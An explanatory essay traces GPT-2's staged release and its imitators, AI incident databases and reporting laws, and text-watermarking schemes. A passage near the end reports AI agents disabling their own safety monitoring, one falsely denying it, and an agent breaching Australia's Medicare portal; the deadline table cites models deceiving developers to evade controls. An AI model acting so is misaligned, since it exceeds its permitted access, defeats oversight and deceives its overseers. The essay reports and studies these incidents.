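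By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. The most likely reason seems to be that GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals, because two of its four sizes had been public since the spring and spammers apparently didn't use them. The staged release may instead have prevented misuse, though this seems less likely. OpenAI also could not observe every use, and careful propaganda would have been hard to detect.

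### The groups that followed

At the end of May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model that writes whole news articles, including the headline and the author's name. It came in three sizes, which matched the smallest, second-smallest and largest versions of GPT-2. The team released the two smaller models and gave the largest only to researchers who applied for it.

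This was almost certainly copying. Rowan Zellers, who led the project, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired the decision. His admission is more believable because he was criticising OpenAI at the time, complaining that it had shown journalists its best model while researchers working on defences got only a demonstration of a weaker one.

Zellers also had a different reason for a similar policy, since he wanted defenders to have the model, whereas OpenAI wanted time to study the risks. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that Grover was the best detector of its own articles. When classifying single articles as real or generated by the largest Grover, a Grover detector with 355 million parameters was right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a GPT-2 detector of the same size. The largest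 Grover detector was right 92% of the time. Keeping such generators private would therefore leave the public with worse defences, and it would not stop a serious adversary, who could collect the data for about $10,000 and train the largest model for another $25,000.

More than 30 research teams had received the largest Grover model by mid-July. Zellers was unhappy with the arrangement because checking every applicant took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules by itself. Zellers and colleagues later released the model to everybody because several other large models were public by then and they expected little harm.

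Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, released a chatbot demo based on GPT-2 in May, discussed the ethics of doing so, and kept its large version private. OpenAI wrote that both Hugging Face and the Grover team had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches". OpenAI had an obvious interest in others following its approach, so its account is weaker evidence than Zellers's own.

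In August the Israeli startup AI21 Labs released only the 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, and noted that it was equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. This size limit is arbitrary enough that the match would suggest a connection even without the company's explanation.

### Two student copies and a full release

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he wrote that he would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. The project had taken him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, plus free computing time from Google.

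OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes his essay of the same name, describes what followed. He talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, and afterward thought better of the company but was still inclined to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Leahy concluded that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers should be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

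The copy was poor. In an *Addendum*, Leahy reported that OpenAI had helped him evaluate it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the copy scored 109 and the original scored under 9 (lower is better). He thought the copy was no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2 and called his decision mostly symbolic.

One commenter on LessWrong suspected that Leahy had given the arguments extra weight because respected people had been kind to him. The post's author replied that an hour with the most prestigious company involved had not been enough to change his decision.

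Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, finished a much better copy of GPT-2 in August and published it. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported results close to the original's on most datasets and valued the computing at about $50,000. They said they published the model because many other people could copy GPT-2 if two students with no experience of language modelling could, and because Zellers had argued that defenders need text generators.

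The Brown students also used code from Zellers, adapting the software that the Grover team had released and leaving most of its settings alone. Withholding the weights of the largest model gives limited protection when the code is public, because somebody with enough computing power can train a new one. Gokaslan and Cohen had tried several times, without success, to ask OpenAI's researchers about technical details. They wanted information about the model, whereas Leahy had publicly asked people to argue with him, so their attempts don't show that OpenAI could have talked them out of publishing as well.

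The Brown graduate students' most lasting contribution was the dataset they built to imitate OpenAI's unpublished one. In April 2023, people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL in full. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was slightly larger than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave openness and replicability as their reasons, and cited historical evidence that scientists' voluntary moratoriums don't work well. But they also tried to anticipate malicious uses before the release, had outside experts review it, wrote a code of conduct that they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to report by email what they were doing with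 the model.

The outside experts came from the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed nonprofit. The Partnership had co-hosted a dinner with OpenAI on publication norms that spring and had since begun a research project with it on the same subject. Salesforce gave CTRL's users questions from early drafts of the Partnership's guidance. Salesforce and OpenAI therefore shared a source of advice but made opposite decisions about the largest model. Both formally reviewed the risks before release, and that practice may have spread further than staged release did.

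### Older sources of the idea

In February, OpenAI acknowledged that biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated how to publish research that people could misuse. Its phrase "responsible disclosure" comes from software security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. That delay has a clear purpose and a natural end. Nobody could repair the public's willingness to believe fake news, so OpenAI's delay instead allowed time for detectors and discussion, and it was hard to say when there had been enough of either.

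The biological precedent was H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it does. In 2011 scientists in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details, but also wanted a way to give them to scientists who needed them. Nobody found a workable system for deciding who qualified. A meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, the board accepted revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in 2012. OpenAI's agreements with its partners addressed the same problem, and were manageable because there were only a few. Zellers had more than 30 teams to check and was already finding it a burden.

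A third source was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 26 authors that urged AI researchers to learn from computer security. It suggested assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, sharing some work only with selected organisations, and letting customers use a system through a central provider without giving them the system itself. Three of its authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were also among the seven who signed the GPT-2 announcement a year later. Salesforce's team cited the report too.

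Another early proposal came too late to influence OpenAI's decision. In the summer of 2019, Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone published a working paper on release practices for research into synthetic media (machine-made text, images, audio and video). They reviewed how other fields handle dangerous research and sorted the options by what researchers release, when, and to whom, all of which OpenAI was already varying by then.

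OpenAI's most original contribution was to stage the release by model size. It could do this because it had trained GPT-2 in four sizes to see how performance improved with scale, whereas a software flaw or a virus has no such range of sizes. OpenAI also deserves credit for going first, which lost it some goodwill among researchers. The claim that it influenced others is unusually well supported, since Zellers and AI21 Labs both referred to its example. It is harder to establish that OpenAI was necessary. The ingredients were public by 2018, and somebody would probably have combined them before long, but there is no sign that the Grover team or AI21 Labs would have done so in 2019 without OpenAI. GPT-2, Grover and HAIM are therefore close to a single case as evidence that staged release was an obvious idea.

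### Was the danger real?

Many researchers thought that GPT-2 did not need a staged release. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in the field had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage. Soumith Chintala, who created the programming library PyTorch, was milder. In a message quoted in KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019), he said that OpenAI's publicity had blurred the difference between starting a useful conversation about language models and announcing a "super-powerful world-overtaking model".

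Others objected that withholding a model hurts research because nobody outside the company can check the results or build on them. This conflicts somewhat with the first complaint, since researchers lost little by waiting for GPT-2 if it was nothing special. But critics could reasonably worry more about the precedent than about this model. If laboratories may keep results private by citing a danger, outsiders can't easily tell whether the danger is real or an excuse.

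OpenAI's researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that the company was cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. OpenAI had also admitted from the start that it was unsure of its decision and that other groups could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. By that standard it did fairly well, because about six months passed before the Brown students published their copy. Eric Zelikman defended the company in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, arguing that GPT-2 was substantially better than earlier models at keeping a long text coherent, even if its method was not new.

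Five years later, Jack Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, admitted that one can be right about a kind of danger and still be badly wrong about when it will arrive (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 from scratch for about $20.

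### From downloads to hosted services

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it did not offer the model for download. Customers applied to use it on OpenAI's servers, much as the 2018 report had suggested. The company's first stated reason was that selling access would help pay for its research. It added that the models were too large for most people to run, and that it could respond to misuse more easily this way. A provider can cut off a customer who misuses a hosted model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

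Hosting also let companies stage a release by offering the same model to a few users and then to more, as they did with the limited releases of 2026, instead of publishing larger and larger versions. This strengthened the old objection from outside researchers, who had waited nine months for the full GPT-2 and now had no date for the release of GPT-3. That summer Leahy, who had withheld his own copy a year earlier, helped to found EleutherAI to build an open equivalent of GPT-3.

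## Incident reporting, from volunteer databases to legal deadlines

A company that hosts its own model can often see what went wrong before anyone else does. It might then tell the public, other developers or a regulator. These three kinds of reporting have separate histories, but their shared name, "incident reporting", makes it easy to credit them all to whoever started one. Public databases of AI harms grew out of lists that individuals kept. Plans for confidential sharing between developers drew on cybersecurity and nuclear power, and Europe's legal duty to notify a regulator closely follows its law on medical devices.

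### From private lists to public databases

Several people were collecting examples of AI failures before anyone built a proper database of them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a timeline of failures in 2016. By 2020, three others were each keeping a list online: Catherine Olsson, who worked in technology; Patrick Hall, who worked in legal practice; and Charlie Pownall, who advised on reputation.

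Pownall's list became the AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies). It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Sean McGregor, by contrast, founded the AI Incident Database to stop developers from repeating each other's mistakes. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the start of his work to late 2018.

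If both dates are right, this is one of the better cases of independent invention among AI safeguards, because neither project was public when the other began and they were meant to solve different problems. Both dates come from the projects themselves, but a report published in April 2020 mentions a pilot version of the AI Incident Database and gives its web address, so the database existed before its launch that November.

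By the launch, the two projects were no longer independent. McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) cites Pownall's list and thanks Pownall, Olsson, Hall and Yampolskiy for collecting incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant started from links assembled by Yampolskiy and Olsson, searched Google for similar cases and read the first three pages of results. McGregor designed the database, but other people had already found many of the incidents.

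McGregor complained that people could not easily search the lists for problems like their own. He gave each incident a number and attached all the news reports about it. Incident 3, for example, had 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He took the numbering from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a security industry list that gives every publicly known software flaw a shared reference. He modeled the search tools on the air accident database of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates crashes. The 2020 paper and the launch announcement, the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, both name aviation and computer security as models. In 2026 McGregor remembered his models as aviation and nuclear power, but the 2020 paper is better evidence.

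McGregor calls his project the "first launched, comprehensive repository" of real-world AI harms. That may be true, but it depends heavily on the words "launched" and "comprehensive", because Yampolskiy's timeline came years earlier.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor groups news stories automatically and, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), did not accept submissions from the public, unlike the two older databases. It also separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for describing incidents, and McGregor writes that he and his colleagues "helped lay" its foundations. He has an interest in claiming this, but he belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts, so he was clearly in contact with the organization.

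Treating these three databases as independent sources would be a mistake. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor, without removing duplicates across them. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). This is Galton's problem again, since an incident listed in all three databases may rest on a single newspaper story. Newer projects are more openly derivative. MIT's tracker adds new labels to records from the AI Incident Database, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of AI agent failures, intended to complement the earlier databases, with compulsory fields for how each failure happened.

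### What aviation does differently

People who cite aviation as a model for AI may mean either of two systems. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of mistakes and dangers from the people involved, usually when nobody was hurt.

The need for shared incident reporting in aviation became obvious in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend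 their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over running the programme in 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the sender with questions. They then remove the identifying details and mail back the date-stamped part of the form with the sender's name, so that NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. The anonymous account goes into a public database, and NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards.

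If the regulator finds out about the mistake another way, it will normally waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who can use the stamped slip to show that they reported it within ten days. The mistake must have been unintentional and not involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots who don't report lose this protection but face no penalty for not reporting.

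Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call this the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by an agency that isn't a regulator. They reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine, dams and pesticides, and concluded that a single system rarely both helps people learn from failures and holds someone accountable for them. A company that expects a fine for what it reports will report less. Aviation handles this by running several systems side by side.

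The AI Incident Database kept only one of the three features that make the pilots' system work, a neutral host. The host was at first the Partnership on AI and later a nonprofit that McGregor helped to found. The database offers neither confidentiality nor immunity, and it has little need for them, because its entries come from published reports and not from people who take a risk by reporting. As a result, it mostly contains failures that journalists or researchers noticed. It seldom includes near misses inside companies, the kind of event a pilot would report to NASA.

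### Confidential sharing between developers

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose lead author was Miles Brundage of OpenAI, mentioned McGregor's pilot project and came closer than McGregor had to aviation's reporting system. Brundage and his many co-authors recommended that developers share incidents with one another, and suggested that a neutral third party collect them under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the company's name. They explained that this would not happen by itself, because the company that shares an incident bears all the embarrassment while everyone else gets the benefit.

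They named cybersecurity and nuclear power as industries to learn from. Nuclear power is arguably a closer precedent than the pilots' system because its reports also come from companies. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute through which they share reports of mishaps, largely out of public view. Each operator had reason to fear that an accident at another company would turn the public against them all.

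*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) repeated the proposal a year and a half later, and called the reluctance to share "a classic collective action problem". The two papers are not independent, since Brundage and several others worked on both. To address this problem, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) added a rule that only developers that contribute information about risks and safety measures would receive it from others. Governments and selected independent experts would also receive reports, but only governments would receive details of how companies train their models.

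In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how much they share. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a network of shared incident data, but he wrote in June 2026 that it had not developed as he wanted.

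He blames liability law. A person who sues over a defective product has to show a harm, and a company's own careful record of harms would be the evidence their lawyers most want. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Brundage and his co-authors had proposed keeping a company's name out of reports to protect its reputation, but had not proposed legal immunity.

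Copying aviation's immunity would probably not be enough. The aviation regulator waives its own penalties against individual pilots. AI companies are at least as worried about private lawsuits, which a regulator can't waive, so a legislature would have to stop plaintiffs from using the reports in court. McGregor instead advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to their liability. This could make each company's products safer, but other companies still wouldn't learn about the failures, which is the problem he set out to solve in 2018.

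### Europe's duty to report

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 would have required providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days. By then the AI Incident Database had been public for five months, and the 2020 report had suggested that experience with sharing might one day inform government rules. But the wording of the duty suggests that it came from a much older source.

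The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires medical device manufacturers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their device caused it or could reasonably have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. The final AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*, also sets a general limit of 15 days and a limit of ten for a death. Its two-day limit applies to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law. Both laws let a company file "an initial report that is incomplete" and finish it later.

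If each number had a one in ten chance of matching by accident, all three would match about once in a thousand times. The 2021 draft offers more direct evidence of a link, because it mentions the medical device law in the same article. That draft had only the 15-day limit. Negotiators later added the ten-day and two-day limits, which made the deadlines more like those for medical devices.

The definition of an incident, by contrast, became narrower. HALMED's *Medical Devices* quotes the law on medical devices, under which a serious incident includes one that "might have led" to death or serious harm. The Commission's draft AI Act had similar wording, but the final Act covers only incidents that actually lead to harm, directly or indirectly. This excludes near misses, which are the main focus of the pilots' system. The Act's drafters evidently reviewed the borrowed text clause by clause and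 decided what to keep.

The databases did later influence European policy. The European Commission said in September 2025 that it wanted its approach to fit with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the reporting duty several aims, including early warning of dangerous patterns and accountability for providers. Wei and Heim would expect these two aims to conflict, since a provider that fears being held accountable has a reason to delay the reports that early warning depends on.

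Digital Policy Alert lists the duty as in force from 2 August 2026, but it may not have much effect yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU has postponed most of its other rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. The chapter containing those rules also determines which systems count as high-risk.

China's reporting rules come from online content control and cybersecurity. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 regulation that requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to complain. Separate cybersecurity measures, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These measures are not specific to AI, and they have little in common with either the databases or European medical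 law.

### Do different deadlines mean separate designs?

Two American states have also passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to report incidents and publish a safety framework. The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
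|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious security breaches such as theft of the model | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
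| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

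The deadlines differ a good deal, but that is weak evidence that each government designed its system independently. The order of events is more informative.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California added incident reporting to SB 53 in July, after an expert group convened by its governor recommended it, and enacted the law in September with a 15-day deadline. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought much of it into line with California's law but kept the 72-hour deadline. She presented the act as building on California's framework.

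New York therefore copied much of the law, but it already had its own 72-hour deadline. That deadline may have come from the rules on data breaches. European privacy law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach, and New York's financial regulator has given banks and insurers the same limit for cybersecurity incidents since 2017. That regulator will now house the office that receives the AI reports.

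California's 15-day limit matches the general limit in the AI Act, but this is much weaker evidence of copying than Europe's three matching limits. California has no ten-day or two-day limit, and 15 days is a familiar period in the United States, where drug companies have that long to report a serious and unexpected side effect. California's drafters could have taken the number from the AI Act, from drug safety rules or from neither.

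The deadlines in the EU's code of practice are easier to trace. The code uses the AI Act's limits of two, ten and 15 days and adds a five-day limit for security breaches, which there was no reason to treat separately in a medical device law. So the differences between these deadlines mostly reflect local habits and bargaining. The idea that a company should tell the authorities about a serious failure was widely accepted long before any of these governments applied it to AI.

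### OpenAI's published cases and the Medicare portal

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

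Brundage and his co-authors had recommended something close to this in 2020, when they asked developers to routinely publish case studies of their failures. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, and there is no direct evidence that the company was following the report. Outsiders could hardly have learned about agents tampering with internal monitoring any other way. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when, so the 19 cases are weak evidence of how often its agents misbehave, or of whether they do so more often than those of a rival that published nothing.

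When a company decides when to report an incident, the government may not learn of it for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

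Even the longest deadline in the table is 15 days. The deadline usually runs from when the company learns of the incident, which may have been some time after the breach, and none of these laws clearly covered this breach. In November 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI only in China, the EU, California and South Korea. California's law covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have applied to a breach with minor effects. A shorter deadline would have made no difference without a lower threshold for what counts as an incident.

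The threshold has been a problem in Europe too. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, pointed out that OpenAI submitted a report the AI Act may not have required. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concluded that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had been reportable, but that future incidents may not be. To make reporting less risky for companies, the Commission has assured them that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The aviation regulator offers pilots much more protection by promising to waive the penalty. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

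## Watermarks for machine-written text, 2022 to 2026

Several groups published algorithms for watermarking text. It is easier to work out who knew about earlier work with algorithms than with laws. Two laws can easily share a reporting deadline by accident, but designing an algorithm involves many more choices, and academic custom obliges researchers to cite the earlier work they know about.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but someone with the right key can detect. Others had been watermarking text for two decades when Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, proposed a very good scheme early in this period. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) presented the idea as the work of one man, who "has proposed an elegantly simple solution".

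### Five designs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random. All the designs below replace this random draw with one that depends on a key. They work only when several tokens are plausible. After "The ball rolls down the", the next word is almost certainly "hill", so the choice of word leaves no room for a signal.

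Aaronson took leave to work at OpenAI in mid-2022 and described his scheme that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Under the scheme, OpenAI would use a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key. The function takes the last few tokens and a candidate for the next one, and gives that candidate a number r between 0 and 1. If the candidates are equally likely, the software picks the one with the highest r.

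The lecture left out the general case, but Aaronson gave the full rule in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). If the model gives a candidate probability p, the software picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p). Suppose one token has probability 0.8 and an r of 0.5, and another has probability 0.2 and an r of 0.9. Their results are 0.42 and 0.59, so the software picks the less likely token this time. Over all possible values of r, however, it picks each token with exactly probability p, because −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p, and the largest r^(1/p) corresponds to the shortest wait.

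A detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recalculates r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In ordinary text each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In watermarked text where the model chose between two equally likely tokens at every step, the average contribution is 1.5 and the total about 300, seven standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a detector needs grows with 1/δ², where δ is the average entropy per token (roughly, how much choice the model had), so halving the entropy quadruples the length of text required.

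Aaronson used sequences of five tokens, so changing one token spoils up to five of the numbers. If an editor changes a random quarter of the tokens, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the sequences remain intact, and the seven standard deviations shrink to about 1.7. Shorter sequences withstand editing better, but they recur more often, and the key favours the same tokens each time.

In January 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simpler method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then adds a constant to the model's raw score for every green token before the next token is drawn. With a constant of 2, a green token is chosen over an originally equally likely red one 88% of the time. A red token with an original probability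 of 99% is still chosen at least 93% of the time, so the model can usually produce a word that has no good substitute.

To test a text, the detector counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g)),

where G is the number of green tokens, T the total number and g the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that 140 of 200 tokens in a passage are green. A writer who knew nothing of the lists would be expected to use about 100, so z is 40/√50, or about 5.7. If every token were an independent coin toss, this would happen about once in 130 million passages.

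People repeat phrases when they write, so the tokens in real text are not independent. Someone who keeps writing "Barack Obama" scores a green token every time if "Obama" is green after "Barack". Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested counting each repeated pair only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) later found that the z-test flagged more unwatermarked passages than its formula predicts. A z of 5.7 is still strong evidence, but a teacher shouldn't tell a student that unwatermarked text would score that high only one time in 130 million.

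In the Maryland team's main experiment, a small open model wrote 200-token passages, and the detector caught 98.4% of them at a threshold of z = 4. Most of the misses were predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised.

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which a user could in principle notice. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a watermark that is practically impossible to notice, even for a user who sends the model any number of chosen prompts. The algorithm first generates text normally and tracks how much randomness has gone into it. A token with probability 50% adds one bit, and a token with probability 99% adds about 0.014. Once the text contains enough bits that the same passage will almost never occur again, the algorithm uses that passage as a seed for the pseudorandom choices that follow. A user can't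 tell the result from ordinary output without breaking the underlying cryptography. They can still remove the watermark, and Christ and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (July 2023), by Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues at Stanford, describes a watermark designed mainly to resist editing. The provider keeps a long secret list of random numbers rather than using the preceding tokens as a seed. For each response, it starts at a random place in the list and uses one number per token. The detector looks for the stretch of the list that best fits the text, allowing for inserted or deleted words. With two open models, it could detect 35-token passages at a false-positive rate of 1% even after random edits to 40 to 50% of the tokens. It could also detect 50-token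 passages that had been translated into French or Russian and back. Aaronson had said that he did not know how to defend against translation.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by tournament. In a small version, the software draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. A keyed function gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score advances, with ties settled at random. Each of the next two rounds uses a different function. The winner of a pair has a score of 1 three times out of four if the two tokens differ, but only half the time if they are the same, so there is no signal where the model had no choice of token. The detector averages the scores over the whole text.

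| Design | Public from | Source of the random numbers | How the key affects the choice | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | November 2022, full rule by April 2023 | Preceding tokens | Largest r^(1/p) wins | Unchanged for each token, but repeated phrases bring repeated choices |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | January 2023 | Preceding tokens | Bonus for green tokens | Changed |
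| Christ and colleagues | May 2023 | An earlier stretch of the text, once it is random enough | Settles each bit of a token's binary code | No change that anyone could feasibly detect |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | July 2023 | Fixed secret list | Largest r^(1/p) wins, or a similar rule | Unchanged within a response |
| Dathathri and colleagues | October 2024 | Preceding tokens | Tournament | Unchanged within a response, in the standard setting |

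### Who knew about whom

The later teams all knew of Aaronson's work. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cited his lecture, wrote that the details of his method were not yet available, and guessed correctly that it involved hashing short sequences of tokens. They could have got the idea of seeding with the preceding tokens from him. But a detector usually has the text without the prompt, so a designer who wants fresh random numbers at each step has few other sources for them. The match is therefore weak evidence of copying.

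The green list almost certainly did not come from Aaronson, because his rule is different and he had not published it. A closer precedent is a 2017 method by Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki for hiding messages in text, which the Maryland team also cited. It divides a model's vocabulary at random and lets the model use only one part at each step. The Maryland team's simplest version does much the same with two lists, while their main version makes words on the green list more likely without banning the rest. Aaronson told AXRP that other people had also thought of favouring certain combinations of words by changing the probabilities. He claimed only to have realised that one could do it with no loss of quality.

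Christ and colleagues knew of Aaronson's project from his blog and cited the Maryland paper. They also had an older link to Aaronson through one of the three, Or Zamir, who had co-written a paper on planting undetectable backdoors in neural networks. Aaronson praised that paper in the November lecture and wanted to use such a backdoor as an off switch for AI. Both watermarks depend on pseudorandom functions, which theoretical computer scientists learn about as students, so this resemblance most likely comes from shared training.

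In the Stanford paper, Kuditipudi and colleagues call the work of Aaronson and of Christ's team "concurrent" with their own. They knew of Aaronson's rule when they published, since his lecture had been online for eight months and they describe the rule accurately. One of the two versions of their watermark uses the same rule. It is closely related to the Gumbel trick, a way of drawing random samples that machine-learning researchers already used, and Aaronson names his own scheme after the trick in *Theory and AI Alignment*. Kuditipudi and colleagues could have reached the rule from the Gumbel trick without him, but the paper doesn't show whether they did. The secret list and the search for the best fit are much more clearly their own.

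They also disputed Aaronson's claim that his method does not reduce quality. When they asked for a list of 20 movies, schemes seeded by preceding tokens produced visibly skewed answers, because the same short sequences kept coming up. Aaronson's claim was correct for any single token but not for whole responses. Dathathri and colleagues later complained that people had used "non-distortion" to mean several things, and defined a series of versions from weak to strong.

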